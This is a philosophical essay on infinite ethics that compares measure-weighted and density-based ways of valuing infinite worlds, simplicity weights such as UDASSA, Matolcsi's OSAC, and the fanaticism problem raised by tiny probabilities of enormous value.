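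Since V is calculated for each world separately, it doesn't require matching up the locations of different worlds. *On infinite ethics* gives a pair of gambles that expansionism can't compare, because they involve two kinds of space-time, X and Y, whose locations have no natural pairing. The first gamble offers a 99% chance of an X-world where every value is −1 and a 1% chance of a Y-world where every value is 2. The second offers a 99% chance of an X-world of 2s and a 1% chance of a Y-world of −1s. If the weights in each world add up to one, a world of 2s has a V of 2 however its places are arranged, so the first gamble is worth −0.97 and the second 1.97.

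On the street, let the weights halve from house to house, so that house n has weight 1/2ⁿ. If every house were at +1, V would be 1. In world A, every fourth house is at −1 instead, and each of these lowers V by twice the house's weight. Their weights are 1/16, 1/256, 1/4,096 and so on, which add up to 1/15. World A therefore has a V of 1 − 2/15 = 13/15, and world B has a V of −13/15.

Every house has some weight, so V satisfies Pareto. If the resident of house 8 in world A goes from −1 to +1, V rises by 1/128. The same change at house 40 adds about 1.8 × 10⁻¹². Both residents gain the same amount, but the first gain raises V about four billion times as much.

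### Why the weights can't be equal

The houses on an infinite street can't all have the same weight, w, if the weights must add up to one. If w is above zero, the weights of enough houses add up to more than one. If w is zero, the total is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is zero. *Sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 2010) describes the same obstacle, starting with finitely many generations. Each of N generations can have a weight of 1/N, but that weight approaches zero as N grows.

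The argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that the weight of an infinite list of separate places is the sum of their individual weights. We can either keep this rule and let the weights differ, or treat all houses alike and require weights to add up only for finitely many places or groups of places at a time.

Unequal weights must also shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith numbers an endless line of rooms in binary. The one-digit rooms have a weight of 1/4 each, the two-digit rooms 1/8, the three-digit rooms 1/16, and so on. He gives the total as 1, but it is infinite. From two digits on, the number of rooms doubles with each additional digit while the weight only halves, so each length adds another 1/4. Dividing the weight by four with each additional digit would make the total finite, and the weights could then be rescaled to sum to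 1.

The weights can fall much more slowly than by half at each house. If house n has weight 1/(n(n + 1)), the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to one. House 8 then counts about 23 times as much as house 40, rather than the four billion times it counts under halving. But the first 99 houses still hold 99% of the weight. Under any countably additive measure, some finite stretch of the street holds at least 99% of the weight, and the same is true for 99.9999%.

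This breaks impartiality even in finite worlds. Suppose only four people exist, all equally happy, in houses 101 to 104. With the halving weights, moving them to houses 1 to 4 multiplies the value of the world by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, though nobody is any happier. Carlsmith thinks this makes weighting worse than expansionism, where moving people matters only when infinitely many of them move. He also objects that a little happiness in the right place can make up for endless suffering elsewhere. If house 1 is at +1 and every other house is at −1, the halving weights give a total of zero. Weights that shrink more slowly may require more happy houses, but a finite number is always enough.

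### Discounting the future

Economists often weight time this way. Exponential discounting gives each period a fixed fraction, δ, of the weight of the period before. If the current period is number 0, period t has weight (1 − δ)δᵗ, and the weights add up to one. The halving weights on the street are the case where δ is ½. At a discount rate of 5% a year, δ is 1/1.05, and a year two centuries from now has about 1/17,300 of this year's weight.

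Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, objects that any positive discount rate makes the long-run future irrelevant. She claims that, at 5%, preventing the destruction of the earth in 200 years would be worth no more than an apartment, if we measured the loss by the output forgone. Her figure for the earth's discounted output, a few hundred thousand dollars, is too low. Discounting at 5% for 200 years divides a value by about 17,300, so if a year's output is $30 trillion, its discounted value is about $1.7 billion. It would take roughly 400 years for that value to fall to the price of an apartment. Still, $1.7 billion is a tiny value to place on everything the earth produces in a year.

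There can be good reasons to discount money, such as the return it could earn in the meantime. A measure over times discounts well-being itself, which is harder to defend. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on weakness of imagination, as *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) recounts. Derek Parfit, whom *Infinite Ethics* quotes, compared it to caring less about the effects of our acts by some percentage per yard. In a spatially infinite universe, discounting by time alone doesn't make the total finite, so the measure must also do what Parfit described and give distant places less weight.

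Chichilnisky calls the discounted sum a "dictatorship of the present" because, whenever it ranks one option above another, there is a period after which nothing that happens can reverse the ranking. On the street, houses 1 and 2 are enough to rank A above B. Whatever values between −1 and +1 the later houses have, A scores at least ½ and B at most −½.

A third street, C, has its first ten houses at +1 and every house after that at −1. With the halving weights, C scores 511/512 and A scores 13/15. The ranking therefore puts a street with ten happy houses and infinitely many miserable ones above a street where three in four houses are happy.

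### Using shares of the street

The other option is to give each group of houses a weight equal to its share of the street. A group's density is the limit, if there is one, of the fraction of the first N houses that belong to the group as N grows. The group containing every fourth house has density ¼, the whole street has density 1, and any single house has density 0. Density is therefore only finitely additive. The densities of two non-overlapping groups add up to the density of the combined group, but the zeros of infinitely many single houses do not add up to the street's density of 1.

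Under this approach, a street's value is the limit of the average over its first N houses as N grows. In A, three-quarters of the houses are at +1 and a quarter are at −1, so its value is +0.5. B's value is −0.5.

| Rule | World A | World B | Gain from changing house 8 in A | Gain from changing house 40 in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1/2ⁿ | 13/15 | −13/15 | 1/128 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Weights 1/(n(n + 1)) | about 0.83 | about −0.83 | 1/36 | 1/820 |
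| Density | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Density scores C at −1, far below A, and swapping finitely many residents never changes the result. But helping any finite number of people doesn't change the score either, so density violates Pareto for the kind of change people can usually make. Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that any rule that scores streets with real numbers must violate either finite impartiality, as positive weights do, or Pareto, as density does.

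Even helping infinitely many people may not change the long-run average. The houses numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on become so sparse that their density is zero, so raising all of them from −1 to +1 leaves the average unchanged. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) discusses a weaker form of Pareto that fits density better. It counts a change that harms nobody as an improvement if the houses that gain have a positive lower density, meaning that from some point on, their share of the houses counted so far stays above some fixed positive amount. When every house is at −1 or +1, the long-run average respects this principle wherever it is defined. The average can violate the principle if the gains shrink towards zero along the street.

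The average also depends on the order of the houses. In Carlsmith's world of infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at −1, the average is ½ if the two kinds alternate and −¼ if three people at −1 follow every person at 2. Some streets have no long-run average, even when their values are bounded. Suppose house 1 is at +1, the next two are at −1, the next four at +1, the next eight at −1, and so on. The average keeps swinging between about ⅓ and −⅓.

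*Infinite Ethics* applies the same idea to space-time. It divides the net value inside a sphere around any point by the sphere's size, then lets the sphere grow. If the result approaches the same number wherever the sphere is centered, that number is the world's value-density. Like V, it can be multiplied by probabilities, but it exists only for worlds that look roughly uniform on a large enough scale. Bostrom also thinks that someone who cares about totals can't treat value-density as the value of a world, since a large good world is better than a small one with the same density.

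Infinitesimal weights do not avoid the choice between the two approaches. Ord measures the size of a set of whole numbers with a hyperreal sum that adds 1 for each member. By this measure the street has ω houses, and the square-numbered houses make up a share of about √ω/ω, which is infinitesimal but above zero. If we gave every house a weight of 1/ω, the weights would add up to one, and helping the resident of house 8 or house 40 would add the same 2/ω. The weighted total would be the hyperreal total divided by ω, so it would still depend on the order of the houses and sometimes on the ultrafilter.

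### Adding the two together

Chichilnisky proposes using both kinds of weight. Her criterion adds a discounted sum, which responds to every generation, to a term that depends only on the distant future, such as the long-run average. She also defines a "dictatorship of the future" as a criterion that ignores any finite number of generations, as density does. She rejects each part on its own, but their sum is neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future.

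If we give half the total weight to each part, A scores ½ × 13/15 + ½ × ½ = 41/60, or about 0.68. C scores ½ × 511/512 − ½, which is just below zero, so A now ranks higher. She proves that every continuous criterion that satisfies her conditions has this two-part form, provided the rate at which it trades one generation's utility for another's doesn't depend on how well off those generations are. Her framework assumes that every generation's utility lies within fixed limits.

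The criterion has to extend the long-run average to streets where the average doesn't settle. This extension depends on a version of the axiom of choice, so nobody can write it out in full.

The mixture gives weight to the distant future as a whole, but very little to any one person living there. With half the weight on each part, changing house 40 from −1 to +1 adds about 9 × 10⁻¹³, half of what it added before. Residents at the far end of the street matter only when enough of them gain or lose together to change the average.

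### Which places have weights

So far every house has had one resident. When the number of people can vary, it matters which places the weights cover, and there are three main constructions.

One weighting divides the weight among the people who exist. If there are finitely many and they count equally, V is their average well-being, so this is a form of average utilitarianism. Another covers every place in the world, inhabited or not, and assigns empty places a value of zero. The third spreads a total weight of one over all pairs of world and place, so the weights within any one world usually add up to less than one.

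Suppose houses 1 and 2 each have a resident at 0.8 and the rest of the street is empty. A new person, at 0.4, moves into house 3. The table uses equal weights for the people who exist and the halving weights for places. For the third construction, suppose this world holds a tenth of the total weight, divided among its houses in the same proportions.

| What the weights cover | Before | After | Change |
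|---|---|---|---|
| People who exist | 0.8 | about 0.67 | about −0.13 |
| All places in the world | 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| All pairs of world and place | 0.06 | 0.065 | +0.005 |

The first construction counts the new person as a loss, even though their life is good and nobody else is affected. It can also favour adding a miserable person over adding people with good lives. If ten people are at 0.8, adding one person at −0.5 lowers the average to about 0.68, while adding ten people at 0.4 lowers it to 0.6. Carlsmith cites this kind of result as a reason most people reject average utilitarianism. The construction also violates separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice shouldn't influence which option is better. A newcomer at 0.4 raises the average if everyone else is at 0.2 and lowers it if they are at 0.8. With infinitely many people, equal weights are impossible, so the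 construction would also need unequal ones.

Weighting all places avoids these results. An additional happy person always adds some value, and the amount doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing, but it can be very small. If the first ten houses are at +1 and the rest are empty, V is 1,023/1,024. Filling all the remaining houses on the endless street with equally happy people adds only 1/1,024.

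How the third construction treats new people depends on what counts as a world. If many worlds exist side by side, and a choice only changes what happens at some of their places, the weights stay fixed and adding a happy person always adds value, though less in a world with a smaller share of the total weight. If the worlds are alternative outcomes, adding a person results in a different world with its own weights. Suppose that world had only a twentieth of the total weight. Its value would be 0.0325, compared with 0.06 for the world without the new person, so adding a happy person would make things worse. To rule this out, the weight of a place must not depend on who lives there. It could depend on the place's position and the world's physical laws, as in proposals that give more weight to places with short descriptions.

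### Values that grow as fast as the weights shrink

All these finite totals depend on the limit M. Carlsmith points out that values might grow as quickly as the weights shrink. Suppose house n has weight 1/2ⁿ and value 2ⁿ. Each house then contributes 1, so V is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If everyone were a million times better off, V would still be infinite, so the rule would violate Pareto, which requires ranking the better world higher.

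Changing the weights doesn't help. For any measure that gives every house some weight, you can set each house's value to one divided by its weight, and the total diverges. *Infinite Ethics* makes the same objection to discounting. Bostrom notes that giving no weight to anything beyond a certain distance would avoid the objection, but he thinks this would make a travesty of the original theory, because it leaves an "ethics-free zone" where nothing counts.

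Slower growth can leave the total finite. If the houses have values 1, 2, 3 and so on, the halving weights give a total of 2. But the weights 1/(n(n + 1)), which shrink more gradually, give the same street a total of ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which is infinite. Weights that are fairer to distant houses therefore require value to grow more slowly along the street if the total is to stay finite.

Carlsmith considers the reply that the locations should be moments of experience instead of whole lives. A life might last any finite time and contain any finite amount of happiness, but perhaps there is a limit to how good or bad a single moment can be. He suspects that this dodges the problem, since philosophers routinely discuss worlds whose values rise without limit. He also doubts that we know how much value can fit into one experience.

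The reply does show that the approach needs a limit on the value of each place as well as a set of weights. The weights can't supply that limit, so it needs a separate defence. Using moments as the locations also spreads a single life over many weights. If the weights shrink with time, a person's happiness at eighty counts for less than the same happiness at twenty.

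## Weights by simplicity and weights by choice

Halving the weight from house to house keeps the total finite, but nothing about the resident of house 1 explains why they should get half of all the weight. Defenders of measures have offered two kinds of explanation. The first is that a place gets more weight if it takes less information to specify, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The second is that the weights express how much somebody cares about each place, so choosing them is part of choosing one's values.

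### From short descriptions to weights

The best-known proposal of the first kind is UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). Wei Dai's *ANNOUNCE* (1998) opened a mailing list in January 1998 for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. That June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), Dai suggested treating each moment of experience as a finite string of binary digits and weighting it by the universal distribution, which gives more weight to strings that shorter computer programs can produce.

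The definition of the distribution starts with a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of n bits gets weight 1/2ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and a program 20 bits shorter than another has about a million times its weight. A string's weight is the total weight of the programs that print it. This equals the chance that the machine prints the string when a fair coin toss decides each bit of the program.

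The total stays finite only if no program is the beginning of another. If every string counted as a program, the sum would be infinite, as it was for the rooms numbered in binary. With this restriction, the weights add up to at most one, and we can rescale them to add up to exactly one.

A simple code shows the effect on the street. It writes each house number in binary, preceded by one fewer zeros than the number has digits, so that the machine can detect where the number ends. A number with k digits takes 2k − 1 bits. House 1 has weight 1/2, houses 2 and 3 have 1/8 each, houses 4 to 7 have 1/32 each, and so on, for a total of one. World A scores 7/8 and world B −7/8. House 8 counts 16 times as much as house 40, whereas under the halving weights it counted four billion times as much.

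The universal distribution's weights are less regular than this code's, because some large numbers have short descriptions. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has 333 binary digits, but a very short program can compute it, so the house with that number gets far more weight than almost all of its neighbours.

Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* explains how to apply the distribution to people. The state of your brain at one instant, encoded in some standard format, is a long string of bits, and the universal distribution gives it a weight. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, this weight is the probability that you are having that experience. Used as a theory of value, UDASSA also multiplies the goodness of the moment by the same weight.

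### Why worlds are not enough

A program that spelled out your experience bit by bit would be very long. Defenders of UDASSA expect the shortest program to combine a description of a universe's laws and starting conditions with a pointer that finds your brain in that universe. If the description takes L bits and the pointer takes P, the program has weight 1/2ᴸ × 1/2ᴾ. Matolcsi (2026) points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that the preference for simplicity then applies to your place in the universe as well as its laws.

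Weighting only the universes and counting everyone inside each one equally would be more natural, but the total could still be infinite. A short program can generate an enormous universe, just as it can compute 10¹⁰⁰. Suppose that for every n there is a universe with an n-bit description and 4ⁿ inhabitants, each with value 1. Its weight is 1/2ⁿ, so it contributes 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases.

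Each universe's weight therefore has to be divided among the moments in it. Equal shares would work in a universe with a finite population, but Dai (1999) notes in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* that there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many observers, for the same reason that the houses couldn't all have equal weights. UDASSA instead bases each moment's share on the length of its pointer, so moments that are easier to locate get larger shares, and the shares add up to a finite total even if the universe never ends.

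Paul Christiano later arrived at the same idea independently. In an edit to *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), he credited Dai and said the idea resolved some of his confusion about infinite cosmologies. By then Dai had abandoned it for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy by its consequences and doesn't need a probability of being one observer or another.

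### Boltzmann brains

UDASSA's best-known success concerns Boltzmann brains, the short-lived observers that random fluctuations could keep producing after the heat death of the universe. If this state lasts forever after a finite period of ordinary life, there are infinitely many Boltzmann brains and finitely many ordinary observers. If you count all observers equally, you should expect to be a Boltzmann brain.

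In a 2026 sequence of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, David Matolcsi first argued that the combined weight of all these brains is negligible. The number of random fluctuations needed to produce a particular brain grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it. Specifying which fluctuation produced the brain therefore takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of atoms, and each bit halves the brain's weight.

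A commenter, Kaarel, found a much shorter description of the Boltzmann brain. It consists of the program that locates the ordinary you, plus an instruction to search the disorder after heat death for the first exact match. The instruction has the same length however long the search takes, so the match's weight is smaller than yours by only a constant factor. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of your weight. Matolcsi's argument assumed that a remote moment must have a long description, but it can have a short one, just as house 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description and therefore a large weight.

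Matolcsi accepted the correction but thinks UDASSA still largely resolves the paradox, because Boltzmann brains go from an overwhelming majority to a small minority, and nobody can do much for them anyway. But that relies on the matching Boltzmann brain having the longer program. On a universal machine with the search already built in, it could have the shorter program, and no later observation would reverse the order.

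### Weighting distributions instead of strings

UDASSA in this form has trouble with randomness. Suppose 100 quantum measurements each come out heads or tails with equal chance. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every sequence of results occurs in some branch. A short program can pick out the all-heads branch, but picking out a typical branch takes about 100 bits, so the typical branch gets far less weight even though the two are equally probable. Hal Finney's *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) describes a related problem in which an observer makes up such a small fraction of all the branches that their weight seems to be essentially zero.

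If moments with long descriptions have little combined weight, we should expect to be in a branch that a simple program could have picked out. Results that look random would be pseudo-random, and a physical constant with no apparent pattern would have a hidden formula. Matolcsi admits that no evidence rules this out, but he finds it suspicious.

Matolcsi's solution is to weight probability distributions by their simplicity, and then divide each distribution's weight among moments. A short program can describe the distribution in which all 2¹⁰⁰ branches are equally likely. If that distribution has a weight of 1/1,000, each branch gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of this. Almost all the branches have no pattern, so together those branches get almost all of the distribution's weight. Similarly, a constant could come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Matolcsi thinks this may be what the people who popularised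 UDASSA had in mind.

The reason to think you are not a Boltzmann brain is now different. A uniform distribution over the first 100 billion years covers mainly ordinary observers, while one over a vastly longer period covers almost only Boltzmann brains, and both distributions are simple enough to have appreciable weight. But almost all Boltzmann brains experience chaos, so if your experience is orderly, the chance that you are one of them is tiny.

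### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. On most machines, a program for our world with Bigfoot in the next room is longer than one for our world without him. But on a machine with Bigfoot built into its language, the program for the world with Bigfoot is very short.

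The usual defence is that switching machines changes weights by no more than a constant factor, because one machine can run the other's programs after reading a translator of fixed length. The AI Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* similarly claims that the ratio between UDASSA's weights and those of a rival sampling rule is bounded by a value that depends only on how complicated the rival rule is. However, a translator of 100 bits allows a factor of about 10³⁰. Enough evidence eventually outweighs a factor that large when people use the distribution to make predictions, but when they use it to weight welfare, no observation could reveal that somebody's happiness had been given 10³⁰ times too little weight.

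Every choice of machine also leaves out non-computable phenomena. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worried that an AI programmed with UDASSA could never accept that such phenomena exist, whatever evidence it observed. He still saw UDASSA as a stepping stone towards a more general account of rationality.

Even with a machine fixed, some people get more weight than others for strange reasons. Rice considers two people on Earth, one of whom is closer to a natural landmark for measuring coordinates. If the pointer to that person is k bits shorter, their experience has 2ᵏ times the weight, though it feels no more real. A person's weight could also change as they walk around a park.

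Joe Carlsmith tests such weights with a bet. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and you care only about the present waking. On his example machine, room 1 has three times the weight of room 2. Someone offers you a bet that wins you $30 if you are in room 1 and loses you $70 if you are in room 2. Your expected gain is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70, or $5, so you accept. But you accept at both wakings, so you always lose $40 overall.

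He also doubts that anybody knows what UDASSA implies. Its implications depend on which programs are shortest, and it is a guess that those programs divide neatly into a universe and a pointer. A shorter program might interleave the two, or might not involve a universe at all. If nobody knows what UDASSA implies, defenders can't count its supposed treatment of Boltzmann brains, or of any other case, as strong evidence for it.

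### The simplest observer

If short descriptions add weight, the simplest possible observer that has wishes, here called Felix, might matter more than everybody else. If a moment of Felix's experience takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than a moment of yours, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times the weight. Every civilisation that worked out the theory would discover the same Felix, and each would have reason to sacrifice its own people to satisfy Felix's wishes.

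One reply is that most of Felix's weight comes from a short program that prints Felix's experience directly, without simulating any universe. Nobody can make that Felix happier. People could help only the copies of Felix in their own universe, and if the pointer to such a copy is about as long as the pointer to a human, they have no special reason to favor the copy over the human.

But the pointer to Felix might well be shorter, because a program could find Felix by searching the universe for anything that matches a brief description, while finding a particular human might require a full set of coordinates. People could respond by putting some easily recognisable artificial material in human brains, so that a short search would find them too. This would restore humans' weight, but doing it is hardly less absurd than serving Felix.

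A more modest reply is to treat the universal distribution as an upper limit on how much a being can matter, not as the amount it does matter. Felix could then count for very little despite its simplicity. But simplicity alone would not settle the weights, because something else would have to determine how far below the limit each being falls.

### Obelisks and written worlds

If people can make their own location easier to describe, they can increase their weight without making anyone better off. Suppose the universe contains 2⁸⁰ civilisations, so it normally takes about 80 bits to specify one of them. If one civilisation builds a golden obelisk bigger than any other, a program can locate that civilisation as "the civilisation with the biggest obelisk". If that description takes 30 bits, the obelisk has multiplied the civilisation's weight by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A party held around the obelisk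 would then be worth more than anything else that civilisation could do.

Other civilisations have the same incentive, and only one obelisk can be the biggest. Matolcsi expects the early stages to do some good by UDASSA's standards, since obelisks take weight away from lifeless rock. After that, each civilisation gains weight only by taking it from another, and they all put their resources into the race. He uses obelisks as a joke, but he thinks a real race could consist of long computations with short descriptions, such as calculating very late digits of π.

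Civilisations might reason about what the others would do and agree, even without being able to communicate, to limit the race or build one obelisk together, but Matolcsi thinks some would defect. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run, but Matolcsi understands the penalty to grow only with the logarithm of the running time. A civilisation that arose twice as late would then be penalised by about one more bit, which it could make up for with a larger obelisk.

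A second case involves a world that nobody could build. People who know that their universe will run out of usable energy write a program for an ideal world with endless time and resources, and include uploaded copies of their own brains. They can't run it, because it would never finish. At first the ideal world has almost no weight, because the program has to describe entire brains and is therefore long. So they print copies of the program across the galaxies. "Run the most common text in this universe" is now a short description of the ideal world, which enormously increases the weight of its inhabitants.

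It is hard to see why printing a text should make the people it describes more real or their happiness more important, though someone could accept both results as surprising ways of doing good. Both cases resemble moving four happy people from houses 101–104 to houses 1–4, which raised the weighted total without changing how anybody's life went. Under UDASSA, you could also move the low numbers to wherever you live.

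### Weights as concern

These cases are most awkward if the weights measure how real each moment is, as some defenders believe. Nobody could detect such a quantity, and people crossing a room would notice nothing even if one side had far less of it than the other. Matolcsi therefore prefers to treat the weights as degrees of concern. Scott Garrabrant had already proposed caring about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity, which keeps UDASSA's weights over worlds but drops the claim that simple worlds are more real.

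Matolcsi also rejects simplicity as the sole basis for concern. He imagines a voice from a burning bush announcing that this is the most just of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles. It would be odd to walk away because you had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds. He thinks simplicity appeals to us partly because we have already seen physics succeed, and that we should start with a broader range of concerns and let our observations narrow it.

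In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi (2026) calls his alternative Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). You choose a set of distributions over worlds and moments and give each a fixed share of your concern. No distribution can contribute more value than its share.

His main example is a distribution over all points of space and time, discounted by 1% per billion years from the Big Bang, with a 2% share. Filling the whole universe with joy would earn the full 2%. The billion years that begin 13 billion years after the Big Bang hold about 0.9% of this distribution's weight. If joy filled 0.003 of space during that period instead of 0.002, the total would rise by 0.02 × 0.009 × 0.001, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Discovering a hundred times as many stars wouldn't raise the 2% share to 200%. (In an infinite space, "0.003 of space" would have to mean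 a density, and no finite group of people could change that.)

Suppose distribution k has share wₖ and gives moment i the weight Dₖ(i). The total is then

V = Σ wₖ × (Σ Dₖ(i) × u(i))

where the outer sum runs over distributions and the inner one over moments. You can collect everything that multiplies a given u(i) into a single number, μ(i) = Σ wₖDₖ(i). As long as the distributions are fixed, therefore, OSAC is ordinary measure-weighted value. It inherits the same bound, provided the value of a single moment is bounded. What it adds is an account of where μ comes from. Matolcsi had originally pictured the distributions as members of a parliament who bargain with one another, but he couldn't find a case where bargaining did better than addition.

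Because the shares are a moral choice, Matolcsi can reject obelisks and written worlds outright. He expects his considered values to include a "no shenanigans" clause, and he sees no obligation to make those values mathematically elegant. However, the clause gives no general test for which ways of shortening a description count as shenanigans.

Some of Matolcsi's distributions are not fixed, however. He also wants to give weight to the average experience of living beings, which makes each being's weight depend on how many others exist. Suppose 100 beings in one branch of reality suffer at −1 and another branch is empty. If people fill the empty branch with 300 beings at 0, the average rises from −1 to −0.25, though the original 100 suffer exactly as before. Even someone who cares only about reducing suffering would then have a reason to populate the empty branch. Matolcsi calls this OSAC's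 weirdest conclusion and the one he is least comfortable with. Averages in general fail separability in this way, and using only distributions over physical places would avoid the problem.

### How much the chosen numbers decide

OSAC is so flexible that it is hard to tell whether the theory supports a verdict or the weights were chosen to fit it. One of Matolcsi's examples lets us check this directly. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible before we look at the evidence, and on both there are a million worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. Under theory A, all of these worlds can support life, while under theory B only one can, and B doesn't specify which. We find ourselves alive in a world with a particular value. How heavily should we bet on B?

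The self-indication assumption, a common rule for reasoning about one's own existence, favours theories in proportion to how many observers in our position they predict. It gives B a probability of about one in a million. Under OSAC, B's weight depends on how much of our influence on what we care about is in worlds where B is true. Matolcsi's relative weights are as follows.

| Distribution | All worlds | Habitable worlds only |
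|---|---|---|
| Both theories together | 1 | 0.5 |
| Theory A alone | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Theory B alone | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Matolcsi thinks we can probably have a noticeable effect only on the distributions limited to habitable worlds, which have a combined weight of 0.6. Almost all the habitable worlds in the joint distribution belong to A, so B's part of that weight is 0.05, or 8.3%. He says the numbers are made up but that the conclusion sounds about right.

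Other numbers also satisfy his rules, which require broader distributions to get more weight and the two halves of a distribution to get less combined weight than the whole. If each theory alone had a weight of 0.4, with half as much again for its habitable worlds, B's probability would be about 22%. With a weight of 0.01, it would be about 1%. The method keeps B from being either favoured or almost certainly false, but its probability within that range depends on the chosen weight.

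The framework does better where a theory makes a precise prediction. If B had predicted the constant's exact value, and scientists then measured that value, the self-indication assumption would still give each theory a probability of 50%, because each contains one habitable world with that value. Under OSAC, we and those who reason as we do affect the whole distribution for B's habitable world but only a millionth of the others. Unless the weights are extremely small, we should therefore bet on B almost as if it were certain.

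Another of Matolcsi's calculations is more fragile. He puts only about 0.1% of his initial concern on mathematically simple worlds. Most of the rest goes to worlds weighted in other ways, such as by how dramatic or how good they are. Our world appears to run on simple laws, so he could influence a dramatic world only if some strange story were true, perhaps one in which a deity there takes an interest in worlds like ours. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then cuts that to a quarter because they are so contrived. Directly helping simple worlds then accounts for 0.1%, and everything else for about 0.025%, or 20% of his total influence. He later lowers this share to 1%, mainly because nobody knows what would help the stranger worlds.

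A commenter asked why the two 0.1% figures should be equal. Matolcsi replied that both reflect how odd it is to single out mathematically simple physics. But if the strange stories had weighed 1% before he divided by four, the 20% would become about 71%. The claim that people should act mostly as if the world is as it seems would then depend almost entirely on the later reductions, for which he also gives rough guesses.

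Matolcsi shares the concern that he could keep inventing weights until he got the answer he wanted. He suggests testing this by having two people apply OSAC separately to puzzles he hasn't discussed and seeing whether they agree. Agreement would suggest that the framework guides people's judgement, though people with similar intuitions might agree without it.

*PSA: There's a third option in the "measure problem"* (2026) finds both approaches unsatisfying. Simplicity weights depend on an arbitrary machine and favour people who are easy to find, while it seems wrong for probabilities, or existence itself, to depend entirely on our preferences. The post suggests adding up everything across all possible realities without a measure, using numbers like Ord's hyperreals. But the answer would still depend on the order of addition, and without a measure we would lose the explanation for why we aren't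 Boltzmann brains. The post speculates that the only principled order might be the one in which a universal machine lists its programs, which could bring back simplicity weights.

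## How unbounded value lets tiny probabilities decide

Weights, densities and hyperreal numbers all deal with worlds whose unweighted total value is infinite. But tiny probabilities can determine a decision even when every possible world has a finite total, if value has no upper bound and a larger prize can always make up for a smaller chance of winning it.

### The definition and where it comes from

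People often give weight to small chances. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes Kayla, who has a slight cough that is probably an allergy. She skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and she might have COVID. She will most likely disappoint her mother for nothing, but her choice is reasonable because the infection could kill him. Fanaticism is the view that such reasoning holds however small the chance, provided the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson defines it for gains. For any sure good and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that the chance of winning it is better. Russell calls this positive fanaticism and pairs it with a negative form. For any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, some finite loss y is large enough that x for certain is better than a chance p of y.

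Both forms follow from maximising expected value on a scale with no upper or lower limit. A chance p of a prize V has an expected value of pV, so it beats a sure good v whenever V is greater than v/p.

Someone who maximises expected value will give up saving 1,000 lives for certain to take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁵, even though the 1,000 people will almost certainly die and nobody will be saved. By the same calculation, they will accept the certain loss of 1,000 lives to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing 2 × 10¹⁵.

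A ceiling on value blocks positive fanaticism. If no outcome is worth more than M, a gamble that offers a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth at most pM, so a sure good worth M/2 beats every such gamble with a chance below one half. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, for people who maximise expected value, positive fanaticism is equivalent to having no ceiling. Negative fanaticism is likewise equivalent to having no floor, so a scale with a ceiling but no floor makes someone fanatical about losses but not gains.

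Ordinary caution about risk raises the prize needed to justify the gamble, but the prize is still finite. Suppose someone maximises the expected square root of lives saved, which makes each additional life count for less. They now prefer the gamble if p√V is greater than √v, or V is greater than v/p². In the example, the threshold rises from 10¹⁵ lives to 10²⁷. Beckstead and Thomas find the same problem in risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed as an alternative account of caution. A cautious person in her theory treats a chance p of winning as if it were some smaller number, r(p). As long as r(p) is above zero and utility has no upper limit, they will still prefer the gamble if the prize is large enough.

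### Infinite prizes and finite ones

One way to escape infinitarian paralysis is to give infinite goods absolute priority, so that people first maximise the chance of an infinitely good world and consider finite goods only to break ties. In *Infinite Ethics*, Nick Bostrom objects that an act which raised this chance by a minute amount would then be right even if it was certain to destroy a million species. He calls this the fanaticism problem.

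Pascal's wager recommends giving up earthly pleasures for any chance of eternal life in heaven. Someone can reply that they don't care infinitely about heaven. Bostrom argues that people who add up value across a world can't give a similar reply, because their method counts some infinite worlds as infinitely good.

Wilkinson presents a similar choice, which he calls Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to donate. One charity distributes bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, as the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed. This form of matter would be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Suppose the chance that your donation makes the difference is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Expected value theory still favours the research, and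 would even if the bednets saved a billion people. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, though he goes on to defend fanaticism.

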